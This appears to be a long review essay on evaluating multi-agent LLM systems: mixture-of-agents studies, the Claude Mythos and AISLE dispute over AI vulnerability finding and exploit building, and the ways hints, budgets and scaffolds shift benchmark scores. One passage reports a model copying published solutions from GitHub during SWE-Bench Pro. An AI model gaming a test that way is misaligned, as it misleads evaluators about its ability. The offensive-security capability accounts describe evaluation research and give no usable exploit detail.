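*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for mixing models. Several models answer a request, and models in the next layer read all the answers and write better ones. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. Several of the researchers worked at Together AI, a company that sells access to open models. Their comparison set many model calls against one model, so it could not separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using more computation.

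*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared one answer from each of six models with six answers from the best of the six, using the same model to combine the answers in both cases. The mixed team scored 59.1% and the repeated model 65.7%. Including weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers, and the added variety did not make up for it. The mixed team scored lower than Wang and colleagues reported, possibly because this version had two layers.

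Li and colleagues also tested small models with different specialities. In the table, a general model combines the answers of both kinds of team, and the mixed team shown is the best of 13 combinations.

| Test | General model | Coding model | Maths model | Best mixed team | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
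| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 36.3% | 49.5% | 27.9% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH (contest maths) | 53.8% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Critics of mixed teams cite this study, but it also shows how much a specialist can help. On contest maths, the maths model alone scored almost 16 points higher than the general model and beat both kinds of team. On code, the coding model alone scored 13 points higher than the general one, and using six answers added only about one point more. Choosing the right specialist improved results in these tests, while blending several brought little or no benefit. Even on a mixture of all three tests, designed to suit mixed teams, the best mixed team led by only 0.35 points. The models are small and date from 2024, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about the strongest general models of 2026.

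Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that blending is the problem. If a judge picks one answer instead, a weak answer does no harm as long as the judge rejects it. They describe the expected quality of the chosen answer as

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

where O is the expected quality of the team's best answer, M is the average quality, and s is the judge's skill, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the best single model scores 70, and a mixed team averages 60 but has a best answer worth 85. The mixed team wins if s is above (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.4.

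In an experiment with 42 tasks, a mixed team with judges won 81% of comparisons with a single model. A team of identical models with judges won 51%, and a mixed team that blended its answers won 18%. These effect sizes are unreliable because the evaluation partly reused the judgement that had selected the answers. With fully independent judges, the ranking was similar but the win rates fell by more than half. The theory behind the experiment also assumes that answers from copies of one model don't differ enough for a judge to pick a better one. That may be true for essays, but it is false for proofs, where only one attempt in ten may be correct.

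Mixing different models seems to work best when they are about equally good. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixture of three small open models of similar size beat more copies of a single model, with the same number of calls. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes choosing a team by testing the candidates in advance and favouring good models whose errors rarely coincide. This method did better than choosing by quality alone.

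Kim and colleagues got mostly poor results when they mixed strong and weak models. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. None of these teams included a model trained for a particular kind of step, so the results reflect differences in general ability more than specialisation.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, tested a system that does include specialists. They trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to coordinate web search, a code interpreter, coding and maths models, and large general models such as GPT-5. The model was rewarded for answering correctly, quickly and at low cost, and for following the user's preferences about tools. Training was necessary because untrained coordinators chose models badly. GPT-5 mostly passed work to the smaller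 GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5.

The trained coordinator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, while GPT-5 scored 35.1% at about 2.5 times the cost. On two other tests, the coordinator clearly outperformed GPT-5 for about 30% of the cost. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA and were testing their own system. The savings are the stronger result, and they support Tomašev and colleagues' cost argument for patchworks.

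The scores are weaker evidence that the tasks needed specialised models. GPT-5 was one of the coordinator's tools, and on one test the coordinator called a large model such as GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. The lead on Humanity's Last Exam is also only two points. To show that the specialised models raised the score, an evaluator would have to remove the coding and maths models, leave the coordinator with search, code and the general models, and measure how far the score fell.

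## The Claude Mythos dispute over isolated code and whole codebases

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found security flaws in large programs and turned some into working attacks. AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding and repairing such flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. However, Anthropic had given its model whole codebases, while AISLE had first isolated the function that contained each flaw and then asked models whether anything was wrong with it.

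### What Anthropic reported

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic searched for security flaws with little human help. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check its guesses. It then produced either a report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing.

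The model first rated every file in the codebase from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. This fits Gao and colleagues' definition of a multi-agent system, with the same model in every role. It is still a whole-task evaluation, because nobody told the system which file or function held a flaw.

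A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Two more controlled tests compared Mythos Preview with older models. In one, the models had to write exploits (programs that attack software through a flaw) for flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This was a component test because the models did not have to find the flaws.

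In the other, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the team graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

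Outsiders could check only a small part of this because, when Anthropic published its results, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and the company withheld details of the rest. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step simulated attack for AISI, which provides independent evidence about long attacks but little evidence about searching code.

### AISLE's reply

Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, responded within two days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort argued that security work is a pipeline of very different tasks: scanning a codebase for places worth examining, recognising a flaw, separating real flaws from false alarms, repairing them, and sometimes building an exploit. In Fort's view, Anthropic had presented these as one ability, which gave the impression that all of them need the strongest model.

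Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased in two operating systems, OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and isolated the function that contained each. Fort gave eight models the functions and some explanation of the surrounding program. Each model answered a single request, without tools or the ability to run the code. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, Fort's grades ranged from A+ for GPT-OSS-120b, which explained the flaw fully, to F for Qwen3 32B, which classified the code as safe.

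After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test and ran six of the models three times on each version.

| Model | Flawed FreeBSD function: correct runs | Repaired FreeBSD function: correct runs | OpenBSD function: grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
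| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Only one of the six models judged the repaired code correctly in all three runs, and three misjudged it every time. Those three gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was present. Their explanations of the original flaw were mostly sound, so they weren't just guessing, but their verdicts don't help anyone decide which code to repair.

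The table also supports part of Fort's argument. Kimi K2 did well on the OpenBSD function and badly on the repaired version, while Qwen3 32B did the opposite. In another test, which used harmless code that looks like a textbook flaw, GPT-OSS-20b was right and GPT-OSS-120b was wrong. A model's score on one of these tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another, so a company building a pipeline has reason to test each stage separately.

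Fort described the experiments as "not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests" and acknowledged that the prompts often contained hints. Some readers took the experiments to show more. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers the repaired-code results, but its headline goes well beyond what AISLE had tested. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, credits AISLE with replicating many of Anthropic's published anecdotes, but those were about finding flaws in whole codebases, which AISLE had not yet tried to replicate.

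### Recognising a flaw and finding one

To find a flaw, a system has to examine the right code and then recognise what is wrong with it:

P(find) = P(examine the right code) × P(recognise the flaw | examine the right code)

AISLE's first test measured only the second factor, recognising the flaw. An autonomous scan cannot succeed without this step, so Fort called the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in one. Strictly, the bound applies only to models that read code without running it. Mythos Preview could run the program to check a suspected flaw, and a small model with the same tools might also recognise more flaws than it did in the test.

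A system can raise the first factor to 1 by examining every function, and small models make this affordable. But nearly all of those functions are sound, so the result then depends on how often the model raises a false alarm.

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, of which 5 are flawed. A model flags all 5, and it also flags 30% of the 9,995 sound ones. The number of false alarms is

0.30 × 9,995 ≈ 3,000

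so only about one flag in 600 is real. At 20 minutes per flag, someone would need 1,000 hours to go through them. In a test that used only the five flawed functions, this model would have a perfect score.

The models in Fort's follow-up gave wrong verdicts on the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs, an error rate above 30%. They would probably do better on ordinary code, because the repaired function is almost identical to the flawed one and Fort thinks the prompt nudged the models towards reporting something. But even a model that is usually right about sound code can be useless for a full scan. For half of the flags in the example to be real, the model could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,995 sound functions, or 0.05%. Three runs on one repaired function cannot show whether a model is that accurate.

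Asking the model again helps only if its mistakes vary from run to run. If they were independent, requiring a flag in all three runs would cut the false-alarm rate from 30% to 2.7%, leaving about 270 false alarms. Repeated runs would not correct the errors of models that are wrong about the same function every time, as three of the six were.

### The same flaws in a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of isolating code. It tested five models on the same two flaws, both in the complete file and in the isolated function, with eight attempts each. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it too has a commercial interest in the result.

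With the complete file, the models reported the right flaw as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. With the isolated functions, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each explained at least part of the right flaw in all 16 of their attempts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times, even when given only the isolated code.

The whole-file scores are somewhat harsh. In seven of eight attempts on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function but listed a different problem first. A system that checked every problem on the list might have caught the bug. Semgrep also used a plain prompt and eight attempts, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs.

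A system can also isolate code on its own. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another vendor, gave the model the right file and let it plan how to divide the file. A separate agent then examined each part and could read other files if needed. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models had only partial success on two other flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

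Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in 0 of 8 attempts when given one request about a whole file, and in 3 of 3 when many agents worked on small parts. The two companies scored their tests differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for scoring alone to explain. Vidoc's results leave out any false alarms from the other parts of the code, and the FreeBSD file had 41 such parts.

Knowing which file to search is also a large hint. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Vidoc paid up to $30 per file, so searching the whole kernel could cost about $1 million. Anyone who can't afford that has to guess which files matter, as Anthropic's system did, or use a much cheaper model.

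### AISLE's scanner

AISLE used a cheaper method, a deliberately simple scanner that Fort described in *System Over Model*. It goes through every file without being told where to look. A small model writes a short security briefing on the file, a second request looks for flaws, and several further rounds challenge each finding. The model can search the rest of the code for a word or name but cannot run any of it.

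Fort first checked the scanner on the complete FreeBSD file, before and after the repair. Three of the six models had also taken the earlier test, with these combined results:

| Test | Flaw reported when present | Flaw not reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, single request | 9 of 9 runs | 5 of 9 runs |
| Complete file, scanner | 6 of 9 runs | 8 of 9 runs |

The extra rounds seem to have removed most of the false alarms, but also some real finds. The scanner succeeded on the repaired file if it didn't report the repaired flaw, so the second column excludes other false alarms in the same file.

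The scanner then searched the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed its own checks. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one previously unfixed bug, and the security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years. Model use for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other tests in the article cost less than $100 in total.

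This is much better evidence than the results on isolated functions, because the system found real, unknown bugs in a whole codebase. It doesn't show that the scanner would have found Anthropic's examples in the same way. A flaw that the scanner detects in a file still has to rank above hundreds of other findings before a person looks at it. Fort reported several candidate bugs in OpenBSD but no rediscovery of the 27-year-old flaw. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in the encryption software OpenSSL.

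An outside researcher, clearbluejar, tested whether the important finding would stand out. *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the unrepaired version of the file with the showcased flaw. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed all the checks, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the showcased flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings passed, and none was the showcased flaw.

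These misses were partly due to chance. Gemma reported the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the right file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the later checks. Single runs had made both models look incapable. The false alarms were harder to remove, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and kept the showcased flaw in all five tests. Because the model had not changed, the result supports AISLE's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal, though someone still had to check the remaining five findings by hand.

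A $100 search can become expensive once people have to check its output. If 300 findings remain and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour on each, checking them costs $30,000, which is more than Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost. AISLE avoided most of this expense by checking only the top-ranked findings, and accepted that it would miss any real flaws further down the list.

### How many of Mythos's findings were real

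Anthropic's case also depends on how often the model raises false alarms. The company later reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4%. These percentages cover only the model's high and critical findings, so they may not hold for the rest.

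In September, Garrity (2026) questioned Anthropic's accuracy figure, by then 91.4%, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's public record listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. But Anthropic (2026) says it also marks an entry as withdrawn when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit creates a new entry, so not every withdrawal is a false alarm. The company's definition of a real finding is generous, since it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

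Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so a real flaw can be less serious than Claude's rating suggests.

Mythos did much worse on a codebase that other tools had already searched thoroughly. Its report on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, listed five "confirmed" flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that one was a real flaw of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are far too few to estimate an accuracy rate, but they show why a rate from one set of projects may not apply to another, since the share of real findings falls when fewer flaws are left.

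Companies with access to the strongest models still relied on people to sort the results, so the system that found the flaws included researchers as well as the models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the models did best when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings.

### Epoch AI's review

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about different steps. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

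Epoch could not say how large the advance in finding flaws was. The number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations disclosed rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The best models also already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark Epoch had for finding flaws. Epoch thought the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

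The later steps can improve the earlier ones because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can build exploits can therefore discard many of its false alarms before anyone sees them. Fort's pipeline treats exploit building as an optional last stage that defenders seldom need, but a model's skill at it may also determine how much checking people still have to do. Separate tests of recognition and exploit building would not measure that connection.

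Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs in the same scaffold. Those models usually stopped after describing a bug, while Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack and proved that it worked. Cloudflare gave no counts, but this is one of the few accounts that compare models in the same scaffold.

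Cloudflare also found that a single agent searched large codebases poorly. It estimated that one agent could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its context window filled up. Cloudflare instead ran about fifty agents at once on narrow questions and had a separate agent try to disprove their findings. Mythos Preview therefore needed a divided system to search well, even though it was better than other models at linking the results.

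### What each side established

Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview, in a fairly simple scaffold, could find serious flaws in whole codebases without being told where to look. Its evidence on exploit building is even stronger, because older models did much worse from the same starting point. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried Anthropic most. AISLE's tests provide little evidence about this ability, since Fort asked models to reason about exploits but never had them build one.

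Anthropic's evidence that finding flaws required Mythos is weaker. In the 7,000-run test, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6 with an equal number of runs. But Fort assumed that Mythos cost five times as much per token. If that is about right, Opus 4.6 might have caught up on an equal budget.

AISLE showed that small models can recognise at least one of the showcased flaws once somebody has isolated the code, and that a cheap scanner can find some real bugs in a whole codebase. This does not establish that small models can replace Mythos, because results on the subtler OpenBSD flaw varied widely even with the function isolated, and the scanner's full false-alarm rate is unknown.

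In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* made the larger claim that AISLE's full commercial system matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. Public records credited each company with three flaws in FreeBSD. In an April release of OpenSSL, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one. The records are good evidence that AISLE's system works, but they don't show how much either company spent or how hard Anthropic had searched OpenSSL. Security experts also built AISLE's system around a choice of models, so the records support testing combinations more than they support Fort's original point about small models.

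A later test on known flaws did not favour Mythos either. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws of one type, ranking 15th of 17 configurations. But Semgrep could test Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and used a different grading method for it. The test did not cover exploits or other types of flaw.

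None of these tests has Mythos and a small model do the same search of a whole codebase on the same total budget. An evaluator could run both models in Anthropic's scaffold and in AISLE's scanner, on code with a known set of flaws, and count the real finds, the false alarms and the hours people spent telling them apart. The budget should include those hours, but Anthropic's figure of under $20,000 for OpenBSD and AISLE's of under $100 for its scans cover only the cost of running the models.

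## How hints, budgets and surrounding software change the score

When AISLE isolated the flawed functions, it told its models where to look. Evaluators can give similar help, sometimes without noticing, when one model does all the work. They may list the sub-goals, advise the model at a decision point, set the order of the work, choose the tools or limit the spending. Each choice rests on an assumption about how a system should do the task, and that assumption becomes part of what the score measures.

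### Questions that lead towards the answer

*Cybench* (2024) compared tests with and without such help on 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. As in AISI's narrow challenges, the agent had to retrieve a hidden flag. In unguided mode, it received only the puzzle and some files. In guided mode, it first answered a series of questions leading towards the flag. Eight models attempted every puzzle once in each mode.

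Guidance made little difference on average. The models found 31 flags in 320 unguided attempts and 35 with guidance. The ranking did change, because GPT-4o went from five flags to seven and took the lead, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Some questions gave away part of the solution. In one puzzle, a question asked which file contained a certain flaw, and the next question named that file. GPT-4o got the first of these wrong and the second right. The two modes also had different budgets, with 15 turns in total for an unguided agent and five per question for a guided one, or 25 on a puzzle with five questions. Comparing the modes therefore can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the extra turns.

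According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview solves every puzzle on the first attempt without hints, so hints can no longer raise the best score on this test.

### The effect of one sentence

*DetourBench* (2026) found a much larger effect from a much smaller change. Agents had to find the relevant provisions in a collection of records, and a page called the "point-in-time view" offered a shortcut to them. The page was always available, and the runs differed only in whether a sentence mentioned it. Four models attempted 40 problems three times with the sentence and three times without it.

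| Model | Success with the sentence | Success without it | Used the page with the sentence | Used the page without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-plus | 98% | 42% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 42% | 77% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71% | 37% | 87% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 38% | 96% | 68% |

Removing the sentence lowered success by 41 points on average and eliminated most of the differences between the models. An evaluator who left it out would see almost a tie between Qwen and DeepSeek instead of a large lead for Qwen.

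### Sub-goal lists for phone agents

In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested a more general kind of help. They gave agents everyday jobs, such as setting an alarm, in 52 Android apps. In direct execution, the agent received only the instruction. In the other condition, it also received a short list of sub-goals that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the instruction without seeing the app. Five small models ran under both conditions, giving 5,165 matched pairs of runs.

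| Type of app | Instruction only | With sub-goals | Succeeded only with sub-goals | Succeeded only without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clock | 37.8% | 40.9% | 265 runs | 193 runs |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendar | 18.3% | 14.8% | 137 runs | 238 runs |

The lists raised success by 3.2 points on five types of app and lowered it by 3.5 points on the other five. Over all ten types, they lowered success by about half a point. The effects were larger in some individual apps. In Google Contacts, the lists raised success from 48% to 70%, but in another contacts app, the same lists for the same tasks lowered it from 35% to 20%.

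Tran and colleagues think that sub-goals specify what an agent should do but not where to find the controls in an unfamiliar app. They interpret the comparison cautiously because when an agent fails both with and without a list of sub-goals, the list may have been wrong. The comparison did not include the most capable models in the study, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result may not apply to them.

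Evaluators can score sub-goals without showing them to the agent. In *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which tests agents in open-world games, the agent sees only the final goal. The evaluation software records which sub-goals the agent reached but doesn't use this record to decide whether the agent succeeded.

Hiding the list keeps it from influencing the agent, but an agent can still succeed without completing every item, as Højmark and colleagues found with milestones. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared whether web agents completed generated sub-goals with whether they succeeded at the task. Agents that completed every sub-goal succeeded 79% of the time, but only 60% of successful runs had completed every sub-goal. Showing agents the list could therefore discourage them from taking other valid routes.

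### Advice from earlier attempts

Advice about a particular decision can help much more than a general list. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected points in earlier runs where an agent could have gone in two directions and the record showed which one worked better. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, 41 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It solved 14.6% of them without advice and 39.0% with notes stating the better direction at each decision point.

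The notes came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so they contained knowledge that a model starting from scratch could not have. The result shows how much a few decisions can matter, but 39.0% does not measure what the model can do alone.

Pan and colleagues also trained a version of the same model as an adviser, using other tasks, and let it choose between the two directions. With its advice, the success rate was 33.7%. On test questions about such decisions, the adviser was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surprisingly, its advice still achieved more than three-quarters of the possible gain. Just knowing which decisions matter and what the two options are may have helped a good deal. An evaluator could test this by giving advice at the same points but choosing the direction at random.

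### Where an instruction becomes a hint

Some of the advice may also have repaired faults in the tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in the original collection. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. One task had the agent list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample" where a reasonable solution would return "Sample.app". No earlier system had passed, but all five systems in the new test did once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending. If any of the 41 tasks in Pan and colleagues' study had this fault, correct advice could have supplied the missing requirement.

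Dan and colleagues rewrote the instructions using a useful rule that the text must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. In the library study, the instructions would include "give the increase to the nearest per cent", which is a requirement, but not "merge the towns that appear under two names", which is part of the solution.

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation make a similar distinction. They say the evaluator should supply any missing fact that would help the model on every task, such as today's date or how its tools work. If the model fails because it lacks a hint that only one task needs, the failure counts as a real limit of the model. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses.

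The sentence in *DetourBench* could be either necessary instruction or extra help. If the point-in-time view is one of the agent's standard tools, the instructions should mention it, and the scores with the sentence included are the fairer measure. If the agent is also being tested on discovering what the records offer, the sentence removes that part of the task.

### Limits on actions and tokens

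Setting an action limit also requires an assumption about the route, because the evaluator has to decide how many extra actions to allow. In a separate set of 25 longer tasks, *DetourBench* allowed about 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, so a task that needed at least 12 had a limit of 18. Five models made 375 attempts, and 95 of the 99 failures came from reaching the limit.

Of those 95 attempts, 47 ended within two actions of success. Two more actions per attempt could have raised overall success from 74% to as much as 86%. Claude Opus 5 failed 3 of its 75 attempts and GLM-5.2 failed 31, so a higher limit would probably also have narrowed the gap between them. The benchmark's designers did not test other limits.

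A larger token budget does not always help. In February 2026, METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. But on AISI's simulated network attack, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

METR checks whether a token limit is too tight by plotting the score an agent would have received at each smaller budget, counting every unfinished run as a failure. If the score levels off well before the limit, the budget was probably large enough. A sudden rise near the end suggests that the agent rushed to submit its work before the tokens ran out.

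### Why comparisons of scaffolds disagree

METR ran that token check as part of a comparison of scaffolds. Claude Code and Codex are coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models, so one might expect them to outperform a general test scaffold. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them.

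Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. METR's time horizon estimates are imprecise, so these results don't rule out a moderate difference.

Both products usually work with a person who checks in, which may have held them back. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user. Claude Code encourages the model to keep a to-do list. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed its own four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, but still submitted it.

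Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired programming tasks and also found that the scaffold had little effect for most models. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by less than one point and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's by 7.5. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. However, the models in this analysis solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

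*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. (Slightly different counts in another table would make the largest gap 10 points.) Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

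That ratio may partly reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. Goose's totals work out at roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that rereads its instructions and earlier work each time. Vats and Golev had more detailed counts for the other two scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, and the gap between those was less than twofold. Dan and colleagues found a difference of similar size for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

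*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reports much larger effects on success. Jason Starace, an independent researcher (not the lead author of PaperBench), tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 research questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace concludes that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do.

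The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Different tools may explain some of the remaining gap, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. A third scaffold, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the three-role version and improved Opus's results about as much. The study therefore provides little evidence that dividing the roles helped Opus.

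Planning first lowered a weaker model's score. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% with the plan-then-execute scaffold, about 23 points below its best result.

The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In the coding studies, every scaffold let the model run commands, and a capable model can do most of the work that way. Answering research questions depends more on how an agent searches and reads the web, so the choice of tools can matter more. Starace also switched off the models' separate reasoning, and a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning.

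The scaffold's effect also varies by model, but not consistently with the model's strength. Inkling was the weakest model in Dan and colleagues' comparison and the most sensitive to the scaffold. In Starace's study, the gap on the harder questions was largest for Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. In *Cybench*, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from seven flags to eight and lowered GPT-4o's from seven to four. Budgets may add to these differences, since *Cybench* allowed 15 turns and METR allowed millions of tokens. None of these studies changed task, model and budget one at a time, so this remains a hypothesis.

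The choice of tools can also change what a test measures. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a leading model with internet access copied the published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### The library study under three conditions

An evaluator can measure the effect of her own assumptions by testing one model under three conditions, with the same tools and the same total token budget. In the free condition, the model does the whole task without further help. In the guided condition, it does the whole task with a list of the five steps, from finding the data to writing up the result. In the divided condition, five agents running the same model each handle one of those steps, pass their results along and share the budget.

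Suppose these are the shares of attempts that reproduce the figure:

| Token budget | Free | Given the steps | Split among roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| 8 million | 54% | 56% | 55% |

At 2 million tokens, providing the list of steps raises the score by 15 points. Dividing those steps among several agents then lowers it by 10, perhaps because the search agent does not mention which release of the records it found. The fair comparison for the team is with the single agent that has the steps, because the team's roles contain the same list. An evaluator who tested only the free and divided conditions would see the team 5 points ahead and might wrongly credit teamwork.

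At 8 million tokens, the three conditions score almost the same, which suggests that the list mainly saved the model from having to work out what to do. If the free condition had stayed at 40%, it would be more likely that the list supplied something the model could not work out itself.

If the free model did better than the guided one, the list probably led the guided model away from a better route, such as using a clean copy of the records that someone had posted online. If the two did equally well at both budgets, the model may already plan this way, or it may have ignored the list, and the transcripts should show which. If the team did better than the guided single agent, the team's agents may have benefited from starting each step with an empty context window. The evaluator could test that by clearing the single agent's context between steps and giving it only the notes that the team's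 agents would have passed on.

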